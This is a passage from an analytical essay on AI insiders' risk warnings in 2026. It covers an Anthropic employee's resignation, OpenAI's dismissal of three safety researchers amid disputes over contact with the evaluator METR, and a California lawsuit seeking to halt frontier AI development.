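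Coxon answered that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he has a financial interest in the industry, but someone trying to raise OpenAI's value would hardly accuse it of gambling with people's lives. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he means what he says, but no evidence that he is right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

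His sacrifice also isn't evidence about the people who stayed and kept their shares. Alexander defends them in his October 2026 essay by pointing out that experts outside the companies are worried too, and that the companies' leaders have been worried for a long time.

The leaders' history is the more convincing evidence. Alexander cites Dario Amodei's discussion of the danger in 2013 and a 2017 podcast from Amodei's time at OpenAI. Amodei feared an arms race in which companies would let safety slide, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of developers to eventually work with an international body. Hedley told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to the question "How do we win?"

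So Amodei did not invent his fear to sell shares. But a sincere belief can still be profitable, and its origin doesn't explain why a company publicises it at a particular moment. The same evidence shows that he foresaw the race years before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021, so he can't answer critics by saying he joined it unaware.

Alexander also argues that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb", and events partly support him. The day after Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders cited AI developers' own fears while promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The Trump administration opposed new restrictions, so the companies were unlikely to get rules written in their favour soon. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that Sam Altman had just complained that the industry had done "a terrible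 job" of explaining AI's benefits, which would be an odd complaint if he were using fear to sell a product.

However, the warnings didn't scare investors away. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The warnings may have helped the price, hurt it or made no difference. Alexander goes too far when he calls all these stories "clearly false", because a foolish plan can still tempt someone. He shows that marketing can't explain why so many people are afraid, but not that companies never use the fear to their advantage.

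Coxon's account of what executives say in private also counts against the marketing theory. He wrote that many of them choose sensible-sounding words for the press but tell colleagues they are afraid. Someone exaggerating the danger to sell a product would sound more afraid in public than in private. Coxon is the only public source for these conversations, though Axios says that dozens of people inside the companies have sounded increasingly "spooked" in months of interviews.

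### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The public can learn from insiders only if those insiders are free to speak. In early October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a programme manager.

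OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose what each person had done.

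The three dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She says it had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

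In a joint letter published on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about Astra's monitoring to the press. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access.

Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had switched on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Greenblatt was one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so there were legitimate reasons to talk to him. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, but the messages that could have confirmed or disproved this were set to disappear.

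A company is entitled to dismiss people who give away its secrets, and nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell whether these three did. OpenAI could say which rule each of them broke without revealing the information itself. Until it does, other employees have to guess which conversations might get them fired. That will discourage some of them from speaking even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, so the silence of most employees is poor evidence that they are satisfied with the company's precautions.

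On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them. They asked for answers by 13 November and a promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information. California's SB 53 bars large developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers with the power to act. It doesn't protect conversations with private evaluators such as METR.

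### The warnings in court

In the suit filed on 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits cite company leaders' warnings in asking a court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026).

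These laws suit the plaintiffs because a court can order a business to stop an unfair practice even if no other law forbids it. Under one test, California judges weigh the usefulness of the practice against the gravity of the harm. An executive who has said that AI might end humanity will find it hard to argue that the possible harm is slight or that nobody at the company had thought of it.

But a judge can't tell from the warnings how likely the harm is. The companies could also quote the same leaders on the benefits of AI and on their efforts to make it safe. And a court will more readily treat a chief executive's words as the company's own than it will a post by Marks, who said he was speaking only for himself.

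The plaintiffs face other obstacles. A private party suing under California's unfair competition law must show that the practice caused it to lose money or property, although an organisation can sometimes count the staff time it spent fighting the practice. Judges may also refuse to decide economic policy questions that they think belong to legislators. In early December the case was three weeks old. Defendants in California's state courts normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so the companies' formal answers were not yet due.

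Public Citizen's suit gives executives a reason to say less about the danger, whatever the court decides. If they said less, the public would lose some of its best evidence of what developers know. But securities law requires a company selling shares to the public to disclose the important risks it knows about. If it leaves them out, investors can sue, and the executives who kept quiet could be sued too.
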